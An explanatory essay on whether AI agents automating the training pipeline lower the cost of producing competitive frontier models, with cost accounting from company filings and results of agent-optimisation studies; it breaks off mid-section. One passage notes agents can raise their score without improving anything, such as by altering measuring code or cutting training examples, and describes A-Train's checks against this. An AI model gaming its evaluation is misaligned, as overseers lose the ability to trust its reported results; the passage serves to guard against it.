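# Whether Automating the Training Pipeline Makes Competitive Frontier AI Models Cheaper to Produce

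## The claim and what a test of it must measure

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at a given date. Few companies build them, largely because the work takes so much computing power. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on computing at over ten times that of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The leading companies now hand much of model building to AI agents, programs in which a language model writes code, runs it, reads the result and chooses the next step. Agents write training code, tune settings, run experiments and repair failures. Some people in the field expect this to lower the cost of producing a competitive model, and so to let more developers compete. Others expect it to make the leading companies harder to catch.

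### How developers make a frontier model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which are set through training. Developers start with text from the web, code, and, increasingly, synthetic text written by other models. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and an optimisation program adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve the predictions. Fine-tuning on worked examples then teaches the model to hold a conversation and follow instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that frontier developers have increasingly emphasised reinforcement learning since roughly the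 time capabilities began to rise faster. Developers evaluate the model throughout the process, testing what it can do and how safely it behaves.

The researcher Andrej Karpathy has published nanochat, a miniature version of the process. The programmer Simon Willison gives its default recipe: about 24 gigabytes of web text for pre-training, then 568,000 examples of conversation, multiple-choice questions and school mathematics, then another 21,400 for fine-tuning. Running it on eight rented Nvidia H100 chips takes four hours and costs about $100. The resulting model has 561 million parameters and can just about hold a conversation.

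Those eight chips working for four hours make 32 GPU-hours (a GPU is the type of chip that does most AI training), at about $3 each. The other common unit, the FLOP, measures the amount of calculation done instead of the time spent on the hardware. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication. A chip that sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100 in training, performs about 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP in an hour. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. At that rate, training would take about 2.8 million GPU-hours and cost a little over $8 million at $3 per GPU-hour.

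That sum covers only the final training run, which produces the released model, and is calculated as if the developer already knew exactly what to run. Most of the work goes into finding that out. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and integrate the ideas that win into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, describes this research as mostly a grind for small efficiency gains in model design, data and software, with the occasional search for something new. The research takes people and a great deal of computing. R&D compute is the total computing used for experiments, synthetic data, models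 that are never released, and final training runs.

### A pipeline that tunes itself

In a self-optimising training pipeline, AI agents propose, test and adopt changes to the process that trains AI models, while people set the goals and check the results. Karpathy built a small one, autoresearch, which runs on a single GPU. Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* describes how the agent edits the training code, trains a small model for exactly five minutes, and measures how well that model predicts text it has not seen. If the score improves, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it.

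One edit halved the batch size, the amount of text the model processes between parameter updates, from about 524,000 tokens (fragments of text) to 262,000. Smaller batches allow more updates in the same five minutes. The score improved, so the agent kept the change. It kept 15 changes in 83 experiments.

At $3 a GPU-hour, 83 five-minute runs cost about $21, plus the cost of running the agent. A person would have spent days on the same work. But a setting that wins in a five-minute run on a small model may lose in a run that lasts months, and a developer has to pay for larger experiments to find out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that writing code and running experiments now take the company's staff almost no time but still require computing. This kind of automation reduces the cost of labor but not the cost of computing, which can even rise because developers run more experiments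 when the labor is cheap.

Much of the research on such pipelines is about speed. *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note from METR, an organisation that assesses risks from frontier AI, introduces economic models of how AI may accelerate AI research. METR built them because it wants to forecast capabilities. Faster research is not necessarily cheaper. A developer that makes two years' progress in one year saves no money if it also spends two years' budget.

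### Three costs that can move in different directions

"The cost of a competitive model" can mean at least three things. The fixed-capability cost is the cost of producing a model with a fixed level of capability at a given date. The frontier cost is what a leading developer spends to produce the best model of its time. The catch-up cost is what a follower must spend to produce a competitive model, meaning one within a stated distance of the best, measured in months or in points on a capability index.

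The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls fast. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019 on 32 of Google's AI chips for a week. The training took 5,376 chip-hours at $8 each, or about $43,000. By January 2026 Karpathy could beat GPT-2's score on a standard set of tests with 24 chip-hours and about $73, so the cost fell by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year. Faster chips, cheaper rental and better methods all contributed. Coding agents arrived only near the end of those seven years, so most of the fall probably happened without them. A test of the claim therefore has to separate the effect of automation from a decline that was already under way.

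To estimate how much automation would add, Ball starts from a figure by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that human-driven research makes the same computing go about four times as far each year. Ball guesses that automation might raise that rate by a fifth or double it, and thinks a tenfold increase is unlikely. At the fourfold rate, reproducing last year's model takes 25% of the computing it took last year. Raising the rate by a fifth lowers that share to 21%, and doubling the rate lowers it to 12.5%.

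None of this measures the cost of competing. In an invented example, the leader spends $1 billion on the best model in year 1. Over the next year, methods improve fourfold for everyone, and the leader triples its spending. A follower counts as competitive if it can afford a quarter of the leader's computing.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-capability cost (year 1's best model) | $1 billion | $250 million |
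| Frontier cost | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| Catch-up cost | $250 million | $750 million |

A follower with a constant budget of $250 million can build last year's best model in year 2. This is real progress, but the follower's computing has fallen from a quarter of the leader's to a twelfth. If the leader had held its budget at $1 billion, the catch-up cost would have stayed at $250 million, because the better methods helped both sides equally.

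The answer also depends on what "competitive" means. Suppose it means matching the leader's model from a year earlier. Doing so costs $250 million in year 2, and would cost only $125 million if methods had improved eightfold. But that improvement would also have doubled what the leader got for its $3 billion, so the follower would meet the standard for less money and trail the leader by more.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give this pattern a general form. Hardware turns an investment *i* into a quantity of computing, *b* = *f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*), and algorithms turn the computing into performance, *p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*b*), so that

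*p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*)).

As both functions improve over time, a given level of performance takes less money to reach, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and a given sum buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. If everyone has equal access to the improvements, capabilities spread while the largest investors stay ahead, except on tasks with a performance ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, where leaders can't improve further and smaller developers catch up. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) provides more recent evidence consistent with this pattern. It attributes advances at the frontier mainly to more training computing, and finds that technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier, where it allows smaller and cheaper models to match known capabilities.

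All three are costs of producing a model, which are easy to confuse with the price of using one. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* says the cost of "a given level of intelligence" falls by a factor of 40 each year, but that cost can include what customers pay for answers. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reports that one of the company's models helped cut the cost of serving its models by 20%, which helps customers but does little for a company that wants to train a rival model.

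### Cheaper intelligence or a longer lead

In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI writes that automated AI research could "bring down the cost of advanced intelligence", to the benefit of people around the world. OpenAI does not specify which cost, but some arguments support the strong reading, in which followers benefit as producers. The economist Parker Whitfill imagines a leader whose models each help to build the next. A fast follower could take the latest model and use it to train a successor without having paid for any of the earlier generations. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026) summarises a model by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson in which extra computing adds less and less capability over time, so even the fastest-growing developers end up with little advantage over low-budget ones.

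The opposite view is that automation entrenches the leaders. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn that it could create a growing gap between the models a leading company uses internally and those available to everyone else, and concentrate economic power in that company, though they call the risk speculative. According to Epoch AI, frontier companies can run more copies of the best AIs on their own research, so their lead in capability could grow even if their lead in computing did not. The research organisation RAND models the extreme case, in which capability, deployment and reinvestment reinforce one another until rivals can no longer catch up, though its model compares competing blocs rather than firms.

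### The argument in four premises

The optimistic case for competition comes down to four premises, and each calls for its own evidence.

1. **Automation cuts the cost of research.** Timings of agents on individual training tasks bear on this, and so do measurements inside the leading developers, where agents work among people, shared hardware and half-finished projects. The saving has to be net of what the agents cost to run and of any extra experiments they set off.

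2. **Research is a large part of a model's cost.** Epoch AI finds that most spending on computing at AI developers goes to experiments, and that MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. That favours the premise, with a catch. Agents most directly replace labour, and if the bulk of research cost is computing, cheap labour may not save much. Settling this takes a full account of what a frontier model costs, and then an estimate of how far research labour can stand in for computing.

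3. **Developers do not spend the whole saving on going further.** Here the record of total spending is what counts. One episode at OpenAI gives some reason for doubt. In August 2026 new security restrictions cut the computing that went to reinforcement learning on its most advanced class of models by 59.2% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of what that freed. This was blocked computing, not saved computing, and it was a single week at a single company, but the chips did not stay idle for long.

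4. **The saving reaches followers.** Agents are for sale, methods leak, and followers can train on a stronger model's outputs (distillation). But as the invented case shows, an equal gain for everyone leaves the follower where it was. In Epoch AI's terms, a tenfold gap in computing stays tenfold. For the catch-up cost to fall, followers must gain more than leaders do, or leaders must slow their spending. The evidence to look for is a comparison of the two groups' gains.

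If all four hold, more developers can compete. Whether they win customers and whether market concentration falls also depend on factors other than production cost.

The effects in the premises multiply, so one weak premise makes the overall reduction much smaller. Suppose research makes up 70% of a model's cost and automation cuts the cost of research by 30%. The model then costs 21% less. If the developer spends four fifths of that saving on further research, its total spending falls by about 4%.

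## Adding up what a frontier model costs

How much automation can save depends on how a model's cost divides between labour, computing and data. Developers rarely disclose this breakdown, so outsiders estimate it from chip specifications, rental prices, share-sale documents and press reports. A full account includes at least seven separate costs.

| Line | What it pays for | How automation could change it |
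|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Computing for the released model | Falls if agents find more efficient methods or prevent interruptions |
| Experiments | Trial runs at various scales | Falls if agents waste less computing; rises if cheap labour leads to more trials |
| Synthetic data | Computing for models that write and check training examples | Probably rises, because agents make it easier to produce more |
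| Failed and unreleased runs | Computing for training that never becomes a product | Falls if agents catch faults early |
| Research staff | Pay, including shares | Falls if the company needs fewer people for the same research |
| Purchased data | Licences, and specialists who write or grade examples | Falls where models can do the specialists' work |
| Research agents | The tokens that agents read and write | Rises |

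Agents directly replace labour only in the staff line and part of the data line, but they could also raise or lower spending on computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list waiting between runs, failed jobs and debugging among the reasons chips sit idle more often in research than in a final run. An agent that restarts a failed job overnight therefore saves computing as well as labour. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI sped up Anthropic's researchers, the company had a strong incentive to expand its R&D compute in proportion, because researchers need computing to test their ideas.

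Spending on AI agents is growing quickly. OpenAI's researchers each use about $600 worth of tokens a day, and some use more than $7,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year per researcher. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that this token use has recently doubled roughly every month. Anthropic has begun to publish how it allocates its computing in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. AI-driven research used about 12% of the company's R&D compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

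When a developer runs agents on its own model, its computing bill already includes most of the agents' cost. Listing their tokens as a separate expense would count them twice.

### From FLOP to dollars

The final training run is the easiest line to price from outside, because analysts can often estimate its size in FLOP from the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Denain and Wu, who work at Epoch AI, convert FLOP into dollars with this formula:

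cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Peak FLOP per second is the most arithmetic the chip could do in a second. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak a real run achieves, which is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Multiplying peak FLOP per second by utilisation and by 3,600 gives the calculation a chip does per hour.

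A training run of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about twelve times Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, would cost about $80 million at $2 per GPU-hour. This assumes chips with the peak speed of Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. That peak is 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second. At 35% utilisation, each chip performs about 3.46 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, or 1.25 × 10<sup>18</sup> per hour, so the run takes about 40 million GPU-hours.

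Both the 35% and the $2 are assumptions, and the estimated cost depends heavily on them. Denain and Wu use 15% to 35% for utilisation in pre-training and fine-tuning, and $1.50 to $3.00 for the price. The same run costs about $60 million at the favourable ends of those ranges and $280 million at the unfavourable ends. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh relays a report that Colossus 1, a data centre now owned by SpaceX, ran at 11% utilisation while training the company's Grok models, compared with 40% or more at other developers. At 11% and $2, the example run would cost about $255 million.

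Reinforcement learning adds more uncertainty, because chips run less efficiently when a model generates attempts at tasks than when it learns from those attempts. Suppose a fifth of the 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP goes to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, and the rest runs at 35%. The reinforcement learning then costs $56 million, nearly half the total, and everything else costs $64 million. Denain and Wu put utilisation for reinforcement learning at 5% to 20% in their main text but at 1% to 10% in their appendix. At 1%, the reinforcement learning would cost more than $560 million.

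The formula prices a run as if the developer rented every chip. Another method spreads the hardware's purchase price over its working life, charges the run for its share of that time, and adds the cost of energy. The two methods can give different costs for the same run, partly because a rental price also includes the cloud company's profit. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates made with the second method. In those estimates, the cost of the most expensive final run has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023 and is now hundreds of millions of dollars.

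If final runs make up a tenth of R&D compute, an $80 million run implies a total R&D compute bill of about $800 million.

### How much computing goes into released models

The figure of a tenth is based on Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went to the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. That estimate covers only one company in one year, so Denain and Wu checked whether the pattern held elsewhere. They used documents from MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), which had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

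Developers pay for a model's computing some months before releasing it, so the study matched each company's spending with the models it released one quarter later. MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 was matched with its 2025 models, and Z.ai's spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with its models from October 2024 to September 2025. Most of the FLOP counts came from Epoch AI's database of models, and the study estimated a range where a developer had disclosed too little. Each count covered pre-training and all later training, but where a company had released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, the base model's training was counted only once.

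Denain and Wu used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs, to estimate how uncertain their result was. In each of 50,000 rounds, they drew a utilisation, a GPU price and any missing FLOP counts from their plausible ranges. They applied the same utilisation and price to every model in a round because they assumed both depended mostly on market conditions at the time. If the assumed price is too high for one model, it is too high for all of them, so the errors do not cancel out.

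| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share going to final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

Final training runs took a minority of the money at all three companies, even though OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai. The exact shares are much less certain than this overall pattern.

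MiniMax's final-run share depends heavily on a single video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is too low because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves its research in the total. Z.ai's share is probably too high, because the company disclosed what it paid outside suppliers for computing but not the cost of its own research hardware, so its true total is higher.

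These are also shares of spending, and the shares of computation will differ. If research ran at half the utilisation of final runs, final runs that accounted for 10% of spending would perform about 18% of the FLOP. Three companies are also too few to explain why the shares differ from company to company, which matters for estimating how much imitators can save.

The figures are also old for this industry. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on computing at $433 million for all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. The 2024 breakdown of spending may no longer hold at that scale, or with agents running many of the experiments.

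Applying a company's yearly share to one model requires another assumption. Research on data filtering or training software benefits every model the company trains afterwards, and there is no single correct way to divide its cost among them. The $800 million in the example comes from dividing research costs among models in proportion to the cost of their final runs. If a company charged all the research to its flagship instead, the flagship would look more expensive and later models would look much cheaper.

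### What company accounts disclose

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, with the US securities regulator on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. Revenue was $16.286 billion and the operating loss was $693 million, so operating costs were about $17 billion. That leaves about $8 billion for everything other than compute and infrastructure, including staff, sales and the share of revenue that Anthropic passes to cloud companies.

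Both sums include spending on things other than research. The compute and infrastructure line covers chips used to answer customers' requests as well as those used to run experiments, and the other $8 billion covers salespeople as well as researchers. Computing spending can also rise because prices rise. It reached $9.863 billion in the third quarter, according to Sacra, and Anthropic blamed that quarter's lower profit margin mainly on $5 billion of short-term computing at higher prices.

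Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the first half is almost no help in estimating what its models cost, because about $72.4 billion of it came from revaluing financial instruments. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes that to the rise in the company's own value. Anthropic's future computing commitments, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion, are similarly unhelpful because the company has yet to spend most of that money.

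The best available figures on the split between research and serving customers are from 2025. Epoch AI compiled them from the two Chinese companies' share-sale documents and, for Anthropic, from reporting by the technology publication The Information.

| Share of expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
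| Computing for customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including all other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | included with staff | 27% | 15% |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

MiniMax spent 3 times as much on R&D compute as on its entire staff, and Z.ai spent 2.5 times as much. The gap between compute and research pay must be wider, since the staff figures include people who do no research. For Anthropic, the table shows only that pay was at most the $2.9 billion left after compute. Epoch AI calls the Anthropic figures somewhat speculative because they rest on a projection from December 2025 and a reported profit margin. The figures don't list purchased data separately for any of the three companies.

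Even formal disclosures leave room for disagreement about what counts as R&D compute. Epoch AI's breakdown lists $142 million of R&D compute for MiniMax over nine months, while Denain and Wu list $141 million over twelve months that include the same nine. Either one figure is wrong or the two define R&D compute differently.

OpenAI's costs are known mainly through the press. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites the journalist Ed Zitron's report of OpenAI's audited 2025 results, which showed $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's cloud computing at $16.3 billion that year, a little under half of the total. The company has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

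A direct comparison with Anthropic would still mislead, because the two companies account for sales through cloud partners differently. When a customer uses an Anthropic model through Amazon, for example, Anthropic pays for the computing, records all the revenue, and records Amazon's share as an expense. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only its 20% share of the revenue from models that Microsoft hosted, and none of the computing cost. Epoch AI estimates that the choice of method may change the companies' apparent computing costs by 10% to 25%.

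SpaceX is even harder to compare. Its AI unit uses data centres that the parent company owns, so much of the cost appears first as capital spending and then as depreciation over several years. Anthropic mostly rents, and *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that its capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026. SpaceX also rents computing to Anthropic, so an estimate of what SpaceX's own models cost would have to exclude the data centre spending that supports Anthropic's models.

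### Where accounts go wrong

The most famous error was to compare the reported training cost of DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek-R1 was later developed, with American companies' whole development budgets. In its December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek stated that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed $2 an hour. It said plainly that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Many commentators nevertheless made the comparison and concluded that DeepSeek had built a rival model for a tiny fraction of the cost.

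DeepSeek's widely quoted figure covers only its final training run, so it should be compared with the cost of another company's final run. If that run took the same share of R&D compute as those of the companies Denain and Wu studied, DeepSeek's total R&D compute would have cost between $25 million and $58 million, excluding staff pay. This is still cheap by American standards, but it is 4 to 10 times the quoted figure. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history. Some critics quoted this as the "real" cost of the model, but that overstates it, because those chips also trained other models and had years of use left.

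The usual mistake in costing agents is to value them at list prices. Epoch AI does this when it estimates how fast OpenAI researchers' use of agents is growing, which suits a measure of growth but overstates the cost to OpenAI. Anthropic reportedly had a gross margin of 40% in 2025, so each $1 of sales cost it 60 cents to provide. At that margin, tokens worth $600 at list prices cost the developer $360, and at a margin of 80% they cost $120. The list price is closer to the true cost when a developer is short of chips, because it gives up sales when its own researchers use them, and when a follower buys a leader's agents, because it pays the list price.

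Leaving out share-based pay understates the cost of research labour and therefore the value of automation. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, but an adjusted profit of $1.62 billion after excluding share-based pay and some other items. The $2.3 billion difference equals about a quarter of its computing bill. Not all such exclusions are pay, however, since in the third quarter they included about $2 billion that Anthropic set aside to match donations.

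Counting the cost of serving customers as research spending has a similar effect, because it inflates the computing costs. In 2025 it would have raised Anthropic's R&D compute spending by 66%, from $4.1 billion to $6.8 billion, but Z.ai's by only 5%. The error also exaggerates how much more a company with many customers spends on developing its models than one with few.

### An account for one model

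In the worked example, R&D compute costs $800 million, including $80 million for the final run. MiniMax's staff cost 34% as much as its R&D compute, and Z.ai's 39%. At those ratios, staff would add roughly $270 million to $315 million, for a total of about $1.1 billion before purchased data. The final run would make up about 7% of the total, other R&D compute about two thirds, and staff 25% to 28%.

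So even if agents replaced the entire staff for free, the model would cost only about a quarter less. Labour's share of the cost could be higher at a leading company, where researchers earn more. If all of the $2.9 billion that Anthropic spent on staff and other costs in 2025 had been research pay, labour would have made up 41% of the combined bill for pay and R&D compute. The true share is probably well below this upper limit. Any larger saving would have to come from computing, through better methods or less waste.

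The agents also cost money to run. If they used 12% of R&D compute, as AI-driven research did at Anthropic in July 2026, they would cost $96 million in compute in this example, about a third of the cost of the whole staff.

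## Measuring what automation saves on individual training tasks

Agents can lower computing costs by finding ways to train the same model with fewer GPU-hours. Several research groups have measured such savings on small tasks, where they can fix the starting program, budget and score in advance. The reported gains range from under 1% to a fourteenfold speed-up. Much of this variation reflects how well people had already tuned the starting program, and nearly all of the tests are tiny compared with a frontier training run.

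### The optimisation loop

The systems differ in detail, but most build on the cycle of Karpathy's autoresearch.

1. An agent proposes a change. It reads the training code and a log of earlier experiments, failures included, and writes down what it expects to help.
2. The agent edits the code. An edit can be a single number or a rewritten part of the program.
3. The agent runs a cheap experiment.
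4. A separate program scores the result. Some systems measure quality after a fixed time, as autoresearch does, and others measure the time training takes to reach a fixed quality.
5. The system keeps or discards the edit, and the result goes into the log either way.
6. The developer tries the surviving edits in a larger run.

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a search on nanochat. An agent noticed that the program was using a slow method to compute attention, the operation that relates each token to the others, and switched it to a faster one. Because every trial had a fixed time limit, the change left some time unused. Later agents saw this in the log and used it to train on more text, which raised the model's test score.

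Across three searches, the agents made 1,197 attempts and kept 45 changes. Failed attempts are still useful when agents can read the log of them. In a 200-trial comparison on another task, agents with access to the log cut the model's prediction error by 0.73%, compared with 0.33% for agents without it.

An agent can raise its score without improving anything. *A-Train* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes how ByteDance's system of the same name guards against this. The system's evaluator first confirms that the agent has not altered the measuring code. A language model then checks the edit for cheating, such as cutting training examples short. Finally, the evaluator times a run on data the agent cannot see. It accepts the edit only if training is faster than with the current best version and the model's quality stays close to the original program's. Comparing quality with the original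 every time keeps small losses from adding up over successive edits.

Luck is harder to guard against, because picking the best of many noisy scores tends to favor lucky ones. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a team of agents turn a raw language model into one that follows instructions. When the agents re-tested 23 of their best candidates, 19 did worse, and the average drop across all 23 was 0.4 points. That drop is small compared with the total gain of about 50 points, but anyone searching for improvements of 1% could easily mistake such noise for progress.

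### Why the larger run decides the value

*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built on Karpathy's autoresearch. Each experiment trains a model for up to ten minutes on one chip, and the starting program uses about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. The $80 million example run uses 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about 500 million times as much. At $3 per GPU-hour, halving the cost of a ten-minute run saves $0.25, while halving the cost of the large run would save $40 million. Almost all of the value therefore depends on whether a change still helps at a scale where nobody can afford a hundred attempts.

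Changes that only make the chips do the same arithmetic faster are much safer to carry over than changes to how the model learns. The finished model comes out practically the same, and a developer can check the speed by timing a few updates on the real hardware. When a change affects how the model learns, confirming the gain may take a complete run. As Chen and colleagues explain for A-Train, such a run can look different from the first update and still reach the target sooner, or it can match the original run for a long time and then fall short.

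The best settings also change with scale. *AutoLLMResearch* (Guo, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. In its smaller experiments, the best rate was about 0.002 for a model with 268 million parameters but 0.0007 for one with 429 million. An agent then had to choose a rate for a model with 536 million parameters and ten times as much text. It reasoned that more text calls for a higher rate, ignored the model's size, and picked 0.0055, the highest value available. After training on how the best settings change with scale, the agent chose about 0.002 and did 0.67% better.

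To teach agents this kind of inference, the researchers used a table of results from experiments that had taken over a million GPU-hours. The agent sees the best settings from smaller runs and gets at most five tries at a larger one. On a scale where 0 is the best known result and 1 the worst, the trained agent's choices averaged 0.035, against 0.247 for the same model without the training. Copying the best settings from the smaller runs also did worse than the trained agent. Guo and colleagues estimate that over 30 tasks their method would use 3.6 times fewer GPU-hours than starting each search from scratch. They extrapolated that figure from fewer tasks, and an experienced team would not start from scratch every time. The method also saves GPU-hours on experiments, not on the final run.

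So far, researchers have tested transfer only across small increases in scale. Auto-Research Arena applied ideas from its ten-minute experiments to a one-hour run and lowered prediction error on unseen text by 2% at the same model size. But a new search had first selected and adapted the ideas for the one-hour run, so the result does not measure how often a single change still helps in a longer run.

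A-Train reports that a training program agents had specialised for one of Alibaba's Qwen models crashed on two of IBM's Granite models. Agents in another search wrote a program that adapts to the model it is given. It trained one of the Granite models 1.56 times as fast as standard code, but the other, which has a different internal design, only 0.36 times as fast. The program had detected that one of its shortcuts would corrupt the training and turned it off, so the failure slowed the training but did not spoil the model.

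OpenRSI, an early-stage open research project, has previewed a larger test in which agents improve pre-training for models of 550 million to 2.5 billion parameters. Each run uses 18,432 H100-hours, which would cost about $55,000 at $3 an hour, still less than a thousandth of the cost of the example run.

### Gains depend on the starting point

| Study and task | Starting point | Search budget | Measured gain |
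|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues: language model limited to 16 megabytes | Leading public recipe | 900 trials, with ten minutes on eight H100s for each | Prediction error fell 0.81% |
| Ning and colleagues: nanochat pre-training | Standard public recipe | 200 trials | Test score rose 38.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, Auto-Research Arena: 50-million-parameter language model | Program based on autoresearch | 100 experiments of up to ten minutes on one A100 | Time to reach a set quality fell from 600 to 210 seconds |
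| Chen and colleagues, A-Train: fine-tuning a 1.7-billion-parameter model | Standard program with tuned settings | 20 hours of agent work | Training time fell from 3,224 to 229 seconds |
| Guo and colleagues: settings for runs of up to 7 billion parameters or 20 billion tokens | A new search for every task | Up to five tries per task | Estimated 3.6 times fewer GPU-hours over 30 tasks |
| Zhou and colleagues: post-training a 4-billion-parameter model | Raw base model | 104 hours on 32 GPUs | Score rose from 15.9 to 67.3, against 66.5 for the vendor's own version |

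On Ning and colleagues' two language tasks, the same method gained 38.7% on nanochat's ordinary recipe and 0.81% on a public contest, where people had already competed to lower the score that the agents were trying to lower. The two scores use different scales, which exaggerates the contrast. Prediction error also falls slowly as training grows, so a 0.81% reduction could be equivalent to saving considerably more than 0.81% of the computing. Still, a leading developer's pipeline surely resembles the contest entry more than the ordinary recipe.

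A-Train's headline speedup shrinks in the same way, from 14.1 times over a standard training program to 3.5 times over torchtitan, a library designed for production use. That is still a large gain, but the task was fine-tuning a small model on one chip. Frontier training has to coordinate thousands of chips, which creates delays that a single-chip test can't measure.

Auto-Research Arena allows a comparison between agents and older automation. Conventional tuning software, which can only adjust a preset list of settings, cut the 600-second task to 510 seconds in 100 experiments. An agent that rewrote the code one change at a time cut it to 210 seconds within the same limit, so agents do add something that earlier tools lacked. However, the benchmark let the agents finish with a slightly worse model than the starting program produced, which made the target a little easier to hit.

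Athanor gives the most complete cost breakdown. Its agents, four copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had no research advice from people and no access to a stronger model. Their 104-hour campaign cost about $11,800, with $10,800 spent on GPU time and only $1,074 on the agents' tokens. At $150 an hour, METR's figure for a junior AI researcher's wage, $1,074 buys about seven hours of work. A person could hardly have planned and analysed the agents' 500 training jobs in that time. The agents' labour was therefore very cheap, but making it free would have reduced the total cost by only another 9%.

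Nobody outside Alibaba knows what the official version cost, so the campaign does not show that agents can produce such a model more cheaply than Alibaba does. Alibaba distilled its small models from its own larger ones. The agents trained on public data, much of which also came from stronger models, so they benefited from other developers' spending. Alibaba's reasoning version of the same model scored 80.5, compared with 67.3 for the agents' version.

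Published gains on production models are much rarer. Google DeepMind reported one with AlphaEvolve (2025), a system in which language models propose changes to programs, automatic tests score the results, and the best programs are used as starting points for the next changes. The company used it to improve a rule for splitting large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit its chips. The new rule made the operation 23% faster on average and cut the training time of Gemini, Google's flagship model, by 1%.

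The two percentages differ so much because the operation was a small part of training. A 23% increase in speed shortens the operation by about 19%, so a 1% saving overall implies that it took up roughly 5% of training time. A developer has to find many such improvements across the program before the total cost falls by much. But this edit did not change the model's learning, which made it easy to verify and safe to use in a real run.

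### From a measured gain to a net saving

A faster program saves money only if the savings repay the cost of finding it. Chen and colleagues express this for A-Train as a formula:

net saving = total time saved on future runs − time spent on testing during the search

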